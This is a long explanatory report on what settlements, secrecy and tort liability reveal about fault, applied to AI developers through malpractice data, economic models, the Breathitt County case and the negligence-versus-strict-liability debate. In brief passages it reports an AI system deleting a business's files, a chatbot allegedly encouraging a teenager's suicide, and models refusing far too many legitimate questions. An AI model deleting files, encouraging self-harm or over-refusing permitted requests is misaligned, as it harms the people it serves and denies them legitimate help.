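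Outside the United States, settlement rates are often 20 per cent or lower, according to Klerman and Lee. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) reports a rate below 25 per cent in Taiwan, compared with more than 60 per cent in American federal courts. Fewer people have lawyers in Taiwan than in the United States, and neither side can demand as many of the other's documents. American figures are therefore a poor guide to what a settlement reveals in a country like Taiwan.

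### How far a settlement should move an estimate of fault

The malpractice study by Studdert and colleagues measured the rates that an observer needs. At those rates, if the defendant made an error in 400 of 1,000 claims, 40 of those 400 would go to trial, along with 138 of the other 600. An observer who learns that a claim went to trial should therefore lower the probability of error from 40 per cent to about 22 per cent (40 divided by 178). If the claim did not go to trial, the observer should raise the probability only to about 44 per cent (360 divided by 822).

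The absence of a trial reveals so little because untried claims include both those that insurers paid and those that ended without payment. The published counts separate the two groups. Insurers paid, out of court, 614 of the 889 claims that involved an error (69 per cent) and 134 of the 515 that did not (26 per cent). Applying those rates to the 1,000 imaginary claims gives the following results.

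| How the claim ended | Claims with an error | Claims without an error | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled with a payment | 276 | 156 | 64% |
| Ended with no payment and no trial | 84 | 306 | 22% |
| Went to trial | 40 | 138 | 22% |
| All claims | 400 | 600 | 40% |

In this example, learning that a defendant settled raises the probability of error from 40 to 64 per cent, a change six times as large as that from learning only that there was no trial. Counting payments after a verdict as well gives about 63 per cent. A settlement is therefore evidence of error, but more than a third of the defendants who settled had made no error.

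### Win rates and unequal stakes

Because settlements are hard to observe, most researchers have instead studied whether the share of trials that plaintiffs win fits the models. Nearly all have found that the share isn't 50 per cent. That alone does not refute Priest and Klein, who predicted 50 per cent for cases where the stakes are equal and both sides can forecast the result accurately.

Joel Waldfogel tested the prediction more carefully by comparing win rates with trial rates. Klerman and Lee report that he found plaintiffs won close to half of trials where few cases (around 10 per cent, for example) went to trial, but that win rates varied widely where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard tested the same prediction on about half a million observations from Taiwan and found "strongly suggestive evidence" for it. New York fits the pattern less well, because courts there decided very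 few cases and plaintiffs won only 29 per cent of them.

Unequal stakes could explain that result if a loss in court also damages a defendant's reputation, but direct evidence for this effect is weak. Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared many types of case and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 per cent lower when defendants had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Plaintiffs' low win rates in malpractice trials also fit the theory, since doctors have reputations to protect, but Klerman and Lee point out that doctors' better information would lower those rates too.

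Changes in win rates are easier to interpret. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue reasoned that people who lose a job in a recession are more likely to sue for discrimination on weak grounds, because they can't easily find other work. Plaintiffs won a smaller share of trials during recessions, so settlements had not filtered out all the weaker cases.

### How mock jurors divide fault for AI harms

Settlement amounts depend on what both sides expect a jury to do, and few juries have yet decided claims about generative AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an experiment published in November 2026, recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents:

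- A fake kidnapping scam succeeded with the help of a cloned voice.
- A user passed an AI-generated weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, who came to harm.
- An author's manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system.
- An AI system deleted a business's files.

The jurors first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system itself. About 36 per cent of them blamed the system in at least one accident. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

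In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system (73 per cent), some of that blame moved to the victim, the user or both rather than to the company. Part of this shift was arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's share. After the researchers allowed for that, extra blame still moved to the victim or the user in 27 per cent of the judgments.

How jurors reassign an AI system's share of fault can greatly change what a company owes. Two jurors each initially assigned 10 per cent of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. One then gave the system's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55 per cent. The other also removed the system's share, but cut the company's to 30 per cent and raised the author's to 25 and the user's to 45. If the author had lost $100,000 and the company had to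 pay only for its own share, it would owe $55,000 under the first division and $30,000 under the second.

In the last stage, the researchers told jurors how the law would turn their percentages into money. A control group learned about rules under which each party pays in proportion to its fault. The others learned about one of four rules with a sharp threshold. Two of these deny victims any compensation, one if they bear any fault and the other if they bear half or more. The other two can make a company pay the user's share as well as its own, one if the company bears any fault and the other only if it bears most of the fault. A calculator on the screen showed the result as jurors typed.

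Jurors hardly changed their findings. Under the threshold rules, 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 per cent) crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) in the control group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to keep the compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. None of the jurors who crossed a threshold mentioned the money in their explanations.

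Real juries may adjust their findings more than the jurors in this experiment did. These jurors worked alone, without lawyers urging them on, and for the two rules about the victim's fault, fewer than half of the judgments began in the range the researchers had chosen as a good test. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Eli Best and John Donohue's study of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 per cent in states where such a finding ends the claim. The comparison can't prove that the rule was the reason.

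If jurors do mostly ignore the financial consequences, the legal rule will affect settlement values almost in full. For example, in a case over a $1 million injury, both sides might expect a jury to assign 30 per cent of the fault to the victim, 20 per cent to the AI company and 50 per cent to a user who has no money. The company then expects to owe $200,000 if it pays only for its own share, and $700,000 if it must also cover the user's. If a trial would cost each side $50,000, the settlement range runs from $150,000 to $250,000 under the first rule and from $650,000 to $750,000 under the second. The company's conduct is the same in both, so settlements from states with different rules are not comparable measures of how careful a company was.

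### Applying the figures to AI developers

The finding that applies best to AI developers is that a paid settlement suggests an error occurred, while an abandoned claim suggests the opposite, so an observer should find out which outcome occurred before drawing any conclusion. The percentages apply poorly. Doctors and courts have had a long time to work out what counts as a medical error, so reviewers could sort the files with some confidence, and they judged that 63 per cent of the claims involved one. Claims against AI developers have no such base rate.

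The missing base rate matters because observers who start with different estimates draw very different conclusions from the same settlement. At the malpractice rates, an observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the developer was at fault should raise that estimate to about 23 per cent after a settlement, while one who began at 80 per cent should raise it to about 91 per cent. They would still disagree about whether the developer was probably at fault.

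The stakes are also more unequal than in most malpractice claims, so careful developers may settle more often than careful doctors do, to avoid follow-on suits. If 50 per cent of defendants without fault settled, instead of 26 per cent, and the rate for those at fault stayed at 69 per cent, a settlement would raise a 40 per cent estimate of the probability of fault to only about 48 per cent.

Finally, the malpractice claims came from insurers that covered about 33,000 doctors, so no single defendant's habits could dominate the results. In contrast, a few companies face most of the suits over AI models. If one developer settles three cases, all three settlements may follow from a single decision to keep a certain kind of case away from juries. They would then be weaker evidence about how often defendants are at fault than settlements by three unconnected defendants. An observer who initially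 put the chance that the developer was at fault at 40 per cent would raise it to about 93 per cent by treating the three settlements as independent evidence. If one policy produced all three, the estimate should stay near the 64 per cent that a single settlement supports.

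## What confidential settlements hide and what discovery brings out

When the parties keep a settlement secret, outsiders may not learn whether the defendant paid, how much, or what evidence supported the claim. The parties can ask a judge to seal the agreement, or drop the suit and sign a private confidentiality agreement. In the second case the court record shows only a voluntary dismissal, so nobody has systematic figures on how common secret settlements are.

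### What silence is worth to a defendant

Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, model a defendant who may have injured other people who don't yet suspect it. A trial would alert them, an open settlement would be less likely to, and a confidential settlement would be the least likely to. The defendant will therefore pay the first plaintiff extra for silence.

Suppose a plaintiff sues an AI developer for $20 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. A careless developer would lose at trial 80 per cent of the time and a careful one 20 per cent. If there are other victims, their claims would cost the developer another $20 million. Those victims are certain to learn of the developer's involvement after a trial, but only 60 per cent likely to after an open settlement and 20 per cent likely to after a secret one. Later claims would then cost the developer an average of $12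 million after an open settlement and $4 million after a secret one, so secrecy saves it $8 million on average.

The plaintiff doesn't know whether the developer was careless or whether other victims exist, and thinks all four combinations are equally likely. The plaintiff does best by asking for $17 million in an open settlement or $21 million in a secret one. If the law allowed only open settlements, the best demand would be $25 million. The table shows how each developer would respond. Total costs include the developer's own trial costs and the average cost of later claims.

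| Developer | Secret settlements allowed | Only open settlements allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, other victims | Settles secretly; total cost $25m | Settles openly; total cost $37m |
| Careless, no other victims | Settles openly; total cost $17m | Goes to trial; total cost $17m |
| Careful, other victims | Settles secretly; total cost $25m | Goes to trial; total cost $25m |
| Careful, no other victims | Goes to trial; total cost $5m | Goes to trial; total cost $5m |

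Secrecy raises the first plaintiff's average return, after legal costs, from $11.5 million to $15.5 million. It also cuts the share of cases that go to trial from three-quarters to one-quarter. The other victims are worse off because their chance of learning that the developer may be responsible falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

Even a leaked amount could mislead. A careful developer with other victims pays $21 million for a confidential settlement, while a careless one with no other victims settles openly for $17 million. Secrecy also removes one reward for care in this example, because a developer with other victims pays $25 million in total whether or not it was careful. With only open settlements, a careless developer of this kind would pay $12 million more than a careful one.

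Under other assumptions, Daughety and Reinganum find that secrecy can leave the incentive to take care unchanged, or even strengthen it, because a plaintiff who can offer two prices can sometimes get more money from the defendant. They therefore oppose a uniform ban on secrecy and would let judges decide case by case.

### When every case involves the same fault

In that model, the defendant's fault in one case is no evidence of its fault in the next. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining*, assume instead that the defendant is equally at fault in both cases. This assumption better fits a developer whose chatbot has one design flaw that affects many users, although the circumstances of each injury still differ.

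The first plaintiff still gains from secrecy, but the later plaintiff now loses more than the first one gains. Defendants pay less on average, which weakens their incentive to make products safer. Total spending on trials falls because more first cases settle and fewer later victims sue.

In this model, a secret settlement is a slightly weaker sign of bad conduct than an open one. Suppose developers' chances of losing are spread evenly between 10 and 100 per cent, each of two plaintiffs claims $100 million, a trial costs each side $5 million, and the chances of alerting the second plaintiff are the same as before. Developers then settle when their chance of losing is at least 71 per cent if settlements are open, or at least 64 per cent if they are secret. The average chance of losing among those that settle is therefore about 86 per cent with open settlements and 82 per cent with secret ones.

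A case against the oil company Conoco shows how much secrecy can matter to a defendant with many potential claimants. Residents of two North Carolina trailer parks alleged that petrol had leaked into their drinking water. Conoco, which was defending more than fifty similar claims at the time, settled partway through the trial, and the court sealed the agreement. A clerk then mistakenly gave a copy to a reporter, whose newspaper published the main terms. The court held the newspaper in contempt and set a penalty to reflect the extra cost Conoco was likely to face in future suits. An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.

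Secrecy can also affect what a company sells. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), a firm learns from complaints how dangerous its product is and decides whether to replace its technology. Secret settlements stop victims from pooling evidence, so fewer have workable claims, and the firm keeps some technology that it would otherwise have replaced. High prices signal a safer product in the model, but secrecy also makes customers warier of them because they can't see the safety record, so the safest products sell less. A firm may therefore prefer to commit to openness if it can prove its commitment cheaply, though it is less willing to do so when secrecy blocks claims more effectively.

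### The Breathitt County settlement

The Breathitt County School District in rural Kentucky, which has about 1,600 students, accused Meta, Snap, TikTok's parent ByteDance and YouTube's parent Alphabet of designing addictive platforms that harmed students' mental health. Its lawsuit sought more than $60 million, mostly for a 15-year mental health programme, and a court order requiring changes to the platforms. *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the judge and the parties had chosen the suit as a bellwether, or test case, from about 1,200 similar ones. All four companies settled in May 2026, within weeks of the June trial date, and did not disclose the terms in court.

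The settlement amounts stayed secret for about a week. Reuters' *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit* (2026) reported the figures, which the district had released in response to the news agency's public records request. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and ByteDance $8 million each, and Alphabet $2.01 million. The Kentucky Attorney General's *17-ORD-095* (2017), a decision about another school board's settlement, explains that promising confidentiality does not exempt a public body from the state's Open Records Act, although different rules apply if a court has sealed the agreement.

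A private plaintiff has no such duty. In June 2026, YouTube settled with an individual a month before a trial in Los Angeles. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) described the settlement as confidential. Character.AI's settlements with families are also confidential.

The Breathitt payments came to about 45 per cent of the $60 million, so they are hard to dismiss as nuisance payments. But they were large compared with the district's past losses. According to MediaPost's *School District Can Proceed To Trial Against Social Platforms*, the district claimed about $64,000 in direct costs and gave two figures for the cost of diverted staff time, $2.2 million and $3 million. Even if the two staff figures are added together, the companies paid about five times that total. Some of the difference may reflect the cost of the future programme,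 and some may be what the companies were willing to pay to avoid a test verdict.

A later deal gives some support to the second explanation. Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (November 2026) reported that YouTube had agreed in principle to pay about $3 billion to thousands of districts. Even if only 1,600 districts shared that sum, they would receive less than $1.9 million each on average. Breathitt received slightly more from YouTube, although many of the other districts are far larger. YouTube may have paid Breathitt a premium for being first, or the districts may have accepted less in return for a deal that covers them all and adds safeguards for teenagers.

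The district's settlement with Google and YouTube involved more than money. Boninger (2026) analysed the agreement, which she had also obtained through a records request, in *Taken for a Googley Ride*. She found that although the suit concerned YouTube, the district had given up past and future claims over students' use of many Google products, including the AI service Gemini for Education. The agreement also provided for training programmes. Google's small payment is therefore a poor measure of how its conduct compared with Meta's. Someone who knew only the amount would not have learned that a settlement about video could limit later claims about AI.

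The case lasted long enough for the public to see some of the evidence, but no jury decided whether the platforms had caused the harm, and no judge ruled on the changes the district wanted. In February, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had issued a 31-page *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026) reported that she cited depositions, documents and expert opinion about each company's platform. Her order shows that the district had enough evidence to go to trial, but it did not decide whether that evidence was right.

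### Allegations and evidence about AI developers

Discovery documents usually become public when a party attaches them to a motion or shows them at trial, and a judge may still seal them. A developer that settles before then keeps most of its internal record private, and the public is left with the complaint. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. In their complaint against OpenAI, his parents alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch ahead of Google. Judging whether that is true requires evidence beyond the complaint, such as test schedules and internal messages.

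Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, over its move away from its non-profit origins, produced sworn testimony. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The deposition is good evidence that the directors received this warning from a senior colleague, but much weaker evidence that the accusation was true. Sutskever testified that most of the supporting material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. The testimony is also more relevant to candour within the company than to how carefully it tested its models.

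Musk runs a competing AI company, so he had less reason than an injured user to accept a confidential settlement. Suits between rivals may therefore make more documents public than injury claims, but those documents will concern the rivals' dispute, which may have little to do with safety.

### What defendants learn from being sued

A defendant's managers can also learn from discovery. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, points out that in a large organisation the front-line staff often know about an error before anyone in charge does. A complaint may describe an incident that nobody reported. Lawyers may then find details that an internal inquiry missed, and their briefs and expert reports can combine scattered facts into an account of what went wrong.

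Schwartz drew on her earlier studies of hospitals and police departments. She conducted 35 in-depth interviews for the hospital research and surveyed more than 400 people who managed risk or patient safety. She also examined 26 law enforcement agencies and, in a separate study, looked closely at five that reviewed suits for lessons. Most hospitals tried to learn from litigation, but few police departments did. Schwartz suggests that an organisation will try to learn from lawsuits only if it wants to improve, believes they contain useful information and has staff who can analyse them.

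Lawsuits give a distorted picture of an organisation's mistakes. Few injured people sue, awards depend more on how badly the plaintiff was hurt than on how badly the defendant behaved, and both sides may exaggerate. Schwartz also acknowledges that there is very little information about what organisations do with the material from lawsuits.

An AI developer may store millions of conversations without knowing which ones preceded a serious injury, so it can learn from a complaint which ones to examine. If it settles immediately, it still gets that information but misses anything more it would have learned through discovery. It may also prefer not to investigate, because later plaintiffs could use what it finds.

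### Laws against secret settlements, and the case for secrecy

Some American states limit secrecy about dangers to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act prohibits court orders that conceal a public hazard and makes private agreements that do so unenforceable. A Texas court rule presumes that certain settlement agreements are open to the public if they restrict information about a probable danger to public health or safety, even if they were never filed in court. South Carolina's federal court will not seal settlements filed with it, but its rule doesn't cover private confidentiality agreements. *Settlement Confidentiality* (Alagood, 2015), a study of fracking disputes, argues that confidentiality clauses shield companies that repeatedly harm the environment, and urges courts to follow the trend towards openness.

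Legal scholars disagree about how much harm secrecy has done. Daughety and Reinganum cite David Luban, who argued that sealed settlements and court orders concealed defects in silicone breast implants, pickup trucks and a sleeping pill. They also cite an earlier article by Arthur Miller, who argued that in many such cases the sealed settlements did not cause further injuries. For instance, regulators or reporters may already know about a danger when the parties sign.

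Defenders of secrecy say it helps both parties. Moss's *Illuminating Secrecy* summarises their argument that defendants value silence and plaintiffs willingly sell it, which leads to more settlements, saves court time and discourages baseless copycat suits. A bereaved family may also want to keep a child's conversations with a chatbot out of the news. In the models, secrecy does usually make the first claim more likely to settle, but the later victims it deters from suing may have good claims.

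California offers some evidence on whether limits on secrecy stop cases from settling. Its STAND Act of 2018 restricts settlement terms that hide the facts of sexual assault, harassment and sex discrimination claims. Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that researchers did not find the dramatic harms critics had predicted, and that some survivors benefited from being free to speak. These findings may not apply to AI injuries, because one developer could face thousands of similar claims and would pay more for silence.

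The California law lets claimants keep their identities private and lets the parties keep the settlement amount confidential. The Texas rule also excludes the amount. A similar law for AI injuries could let other users learn of a danger without revealing a family's identity, but outsiders trying to judge the developer's conduct would still not know how much it had paid.

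## When liability deters and when it only sets a price

A settlement costs a developer money even if the terms stay secret, so a developer that expects to pay settlements has a reason to avoid harming people. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how the expected payment compares with the cost of taking care. Economists model this comparison by assuming that a company minimises its own costs. Real companies do this less consistently, but Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the assumption fits sophisticated businesses best.

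### When a precaution pays

In the model, a developer takes a precaution if it costs less than the resulting fall in expected liability. Suppose a new AI system could cause $10 billion of harm, for instance by helping criminals to shut down a power grid. Extra safeguards would cost $50 million and cut the chance of this harm from 2 to 1 per cent. They would prevent $100 million of harm on average, twice what they cost. A developer that was sure to pay for the whole harm would add the safeguards, because its expected liability would fall by that $100 million.

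The American judge Learned Hand used a similar comparison to define negligence. *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) uses *B* for the burden of a precaution, *p* for the resulting fall in the probability of an accident, and *L* for the liability if the accident happens. The precaution saves money when *B* < *pL*, or equivalently when *L* > *B*/*p*. Here *B*/*p* is $50 million divided by 0.01, or $5 billion, so the developer will add the safeguards only if it expects the harm to cost it more than that.

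### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to, among other things, abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

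If courts make no mistakes and the developer can pay, either rule leads it to add the safeguards. Adding them cuts its expected damages from $200 million to $100 million under strict liability, and to zero under negligence, because a careful developer isn't liable under that rule.

Negligence and strict liability differ more in their effect on activity level. Ramakrishnan imagines a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the choice careless. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any accident on those miles, and so would take the long route only if the view was worth the added risk.

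A developer that has added its safeguards is in a similar position, since releasing the model still causes $100 million of harm on average. If it expects to earn $60 million before paying for any harm, it will release the model under a negligence rule and hold it back under strict liability. Holding it back is the better result if nobody else benefits. But if the public would gain another $70 million that the developer can't charge for, the total benefit of $130 million exceeds the harm, and strict liability prevents a worthwhile release.

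### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something it forbids. Living Economics, an educational website, gives the example that many people treat a parking ticket as the price of a convenience but see a fine for drunk driving as punishment for something nobody should do.

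Cooter explains that a price should match the victim's loss, whereas a sanction has to exceed the wrongdoer's gain. If a developer gains $80 million from an act that does $50 million of harm, a price of $50 million leaves it $30 million better off, so it goes ahead. A sanction would have to be more than $80 million. Judging whether a settlement worked as a sanction therefore requires comparing it with the developer's gain, which is seldom public.

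On the standard economic view, efficient liability is a price equal to the full harm. The victims are then no worse off, and the company acts only when it gains more than they lose. The objection that a settlement was "only a price" is a good one if the price was too low, or if nobody should be able to buy the right to cause that harm.

Cooter's main example of the second kind is the death of a child. A parent may feel that no sum could make up for it, in which case damages cannot compensate the parent. Cooter would instead use damages to enforce the community's standard of care. If that standard requires a company to spend $100 to reduce the chance of a child's death by 0.0001, damages should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million. That amount makes the required precaution worth its cost to the company, but it is not an estimate of the value of the child's life.

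Cooter also favours sanctions when people could have made a deal beforehand. If anyone could take another person's golf clubs and pay later, a court would have to estimate the price the owner would have accepted, which a sale would establish more cheaply. The same reasoning counts against letting a developer take material it could have licensed and pay for it after being sued.

### Two ways the price can be too low

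If the developer in the power-grid example has only $3 billion, it can't lose more than that. The safeguards cost $50 million but save it only 1 per cent of $3 billion, or $30 million, so it skips them. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. It still has a reason to avoid the harm, which would ruin it, but it ignores the $7 billion it could never pay.

A developer with ample money may also skip the safeguards if it expects to pay for only 40 per cent of the harms it causes, because some victims may never discover its role and others may be unable to prove it. On average, the harm then costs the developer $4 billion and the safeguards save it $40 million.

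Higher damages can correct this second failure. Cooter's rule is to divide the damages by the share of harms for which the injurer pays. Here that share is 40 per cent, so the developer would owe $25 billion instead of $10 billion in the cases it lost. The safeguards would then save it 40 per cent of $250 million, which is the full $100 million. But the increase makes no difference to a developer with only $3 billion, which loses all of it whether the court awards $10 billion or $25 billion.

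The table shows how much the safeguards save each kind of developer. They cost $50 million, so a developer adds them only if they would save it more than that.

| Developer | Strict liability | Strict liability with damages multiplied by 2.5 | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay any award, and pays for every harm | $100m | $250m | $200m |
| Can pay any award, but pays for 40% of harms | $40m | $100m | $80m |
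| Can pay only $3bn, and pays for every harm up to that sum | $30m | $30m | $60m |
| Can pay only $3bn, and pays for 40% of harms | $12m | $12m | $24m |

Using the multiplier where it isn't needed can make a developer overspend on prevention. In the first row, a developer that already pays for every harm would spend up to $250 million to prevent $100 million of harm.

Negligence does better than ordinary strict liability in the third row because taking care eliminates the developer's whole bill instead of halving it. That advantage depends on accurate courts. If courts wrongly cleared one in five careless developers and wrongly blamed one in five careful ones, the safeguards would save the $3 billion developer only $42 million, and it would skip them again. A developer with both problems skips the safeguards under every rule in the table.

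### What weakens deterrence at the frontier

The gap between the harm a company can cause and the amount it can lose grows as its models become more powerful. If the power-grid attack did $100 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, the safeguards would be worth ten times as much to the public but no more to a developer with $3 billion. Courts may widen the gap. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published on the legal site Lawfare, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair.

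A company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may become more reckless while it waits for judgment. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. For example, a developer with $3 billion that expects to owe $5 billion is worth nothing to its owners. Rushing out a product with a 30 per cent chance of earning $4 billion and a 70 per cent chance of losing $2 billion would lose $200 million on average. But the owners would keep $2 billion if the product succeeded, and the plaintiffs would bear the loss if it failed.

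Victims may also struggle to connect a harm to a developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, where the victim may be unable to identify the system. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Operational Agency* (2026) that when agents hand work to other agents, it becomes harder to see how a person's instruction led to the harmful act.

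Negligence adds another problem of proof. The plaintiff must show that the developer tested too little, that the model caused an injury, and that proper testing would have prevented it. The last is difficult to show when nobody can trace how the model produced its answer. Weil treats this as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation, but a plaintiff who settles before discovery may not have evidence of either.

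Harms spread thinly across many people may produce no lawsuit. If a model's bad advice costs two million people $50 each, the total is $100 million, but hardly anyone would sue alone over $50, and a class action works only if the victims' claims are similar enough. Election interference may harm a whole country without giving any voter an injury a court would recognise.

Lawsuits also take years. A developer that discounts future costs by 15 per cent a year, and expects to pay five years after the harm, treats a $10 billion bill as slightly less than $5 billion today. In the power-grid example, this discount alone is enough to make the developer skip the safeguards, unless the court adds interest. Because cases are slow and most settle, they also produce few rulings from which other developers can learn what care requires. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that companies dread long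 litigation itself, which strengthens their incentive to avoid it.

The advantage of launching first is a harder problem to fix, because it can outweigh even liability for the full harm. Suppose the safeguards also delay the launch by a month, and the developer loses $80 million of business to a rival. The safeguards now cost the developer $130 million in total, more than the $100 million it would save. If the rival serves the customers just as well, the $80 million is not a loss to society, and the safeguards are still worth having. The delay costs the developer more if the rival skips its own safeguards. Weil (2024) concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the law is unlikely to hold one company responsible for making another hurry.

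Finally, a developer responds to the risk it perceives. If the safeguards would cut the chance of disaster from 2 to 1 per cent, but the developer believes the figures are 0.4 and 0.2 per cent, it expects them to save only $20 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction. The companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger.

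### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Legal scholars have mostly assumed that negligence law is a poor fit for AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, as the main liability rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Negligence is also the only kind of liability for accidental harm that clearly applies to developers of these models today, because courts have not settled whether AI models count as products.

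His main argument is about benefits that developers can't charge for. He imagines a model that teaches a novice programming so well that the novice can steal someone's cryptocurrency. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though it had only offered good lessons. Similarly, a developer that had to pay whenever a user misused dosage advice would train its model to refuse far too many questions. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

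Weil answers that governments should charge developers for the harms and subsidise the benefits separately. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and letting developers avoid paying for the risks they create is a poorly targeted way to increase that support. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change which questions a developer lets its model answer. A company that receives a $1 billion grant gets the money whether or not its model answers questions about medicine, so it still gains by having the model refuse them. Only a payment tied to useful answers would change that, and he doubts that any legislature could design one.

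The reply is persuasive for everyday uses, where useful answers vastly outnumber harmful ones. It is less persuasive for a capability such as planning an attack on a power grid, and some supporters of strict liability would limit strict liability to such capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or help the software's owner repair them, and a rule based only on the attacks would discourage both uses.

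Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about harms that no known precaution could have prevented. In a July 2026 paper, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" on these cases, because a court can't name a reasonable step the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself have been careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, for example, OpenAI said it had tested its model thoroughly.

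However, the standard in the drug case is hard to meet. An AI model that helps millions of people but carries a small chance of disaster is not too harmful for anyone to use, so a jury would have to weigh large, visible benefits against a risk that experts dispute. Negligence law can cover a developer's decision to release a model, but it is likely to do so less reliably than strict liability.

Another advantage of strict liability is that plaintiffs don't have to pay for expert evidence about a developer's safety work. Ramakrishnan's proposal would achieve much the same within negligence by letting the jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone, for instance if it encouraged a user to commit suicide. Plaintiffs would spend less to bring a good claim and could expect larger settlements.

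He acknowledges that this would weaken one of negligence's strengths. When plaintiffs must prove carelessness, they have more reason to uncover and publicise how a company made its decisions, and the damage to its reputation may deter it more than the award does. But he thinks plaintiffs would still look for such evidence, because proof of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages. He also considers it unfair to make injured people pay for investigations that mainly benefit the public.

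Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency follows the third row of the table. His example is a developer that has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safety measures would cost $10 million and cut the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, advanced ones would cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5 per cent, and comprehensive ones would cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the basic measures are cheapest for it, at $60 million including expected liability. The advanced measures would cost it $75 million in total, although they would prevent another $1 billion of expected harm.

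He argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive measures. His numbers support this better for the advanced measures than for the comprehensive ones. If courts required the advanced measures, the developer could spend $50 million on them and avoid an expected cost of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive measures, avoiding that same cost would take $200 million, so the developer would do better to buy the basic measures and risk being found negligent. Negligence therefore improves the incentives of a company that cannot pay for a disaster, but only up to a limit. If a court demands more than that, the company may take less care than it would have under a slightly lower standard.

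### The incentive not to know

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that, under any form of liability, a developer that expects to find dangers in its models may prefer not to look for them. Testing creates records that plaintiffs can later use to show that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew it might. That knowledge can expose the developer to punitive damages. But the developer can also cite its testing as proof of care, as OpenAI did.

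A developer might suspect that its model has a flaw likely to cause $100 million of harm. Many victims will never sue, so it expects to pay only $20 million if it has no record of the flaw. If it tests the model, confirms the flaw and releases the model anyway, punitive damages raise the expected payment to $60 million. A repair costs $40 million, so the developer will repair the flaw if it confirms it, but it expects to spend less by not testing. If it had to pay for the full $100 million of harm whether or not it knew about the flaw, it would test the model and make the repair. Much of the incentive not to know therefore comes from liability that is too low when nobody can prove the developer knew.

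Ramakrishnan now doubts that strict liability, which van der Merwe and colleagues suggested as one remedy in 2024, would do much to solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, but juries would still award more against a company that knew of the danger. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more damaging, because plaintiffs would need little else.

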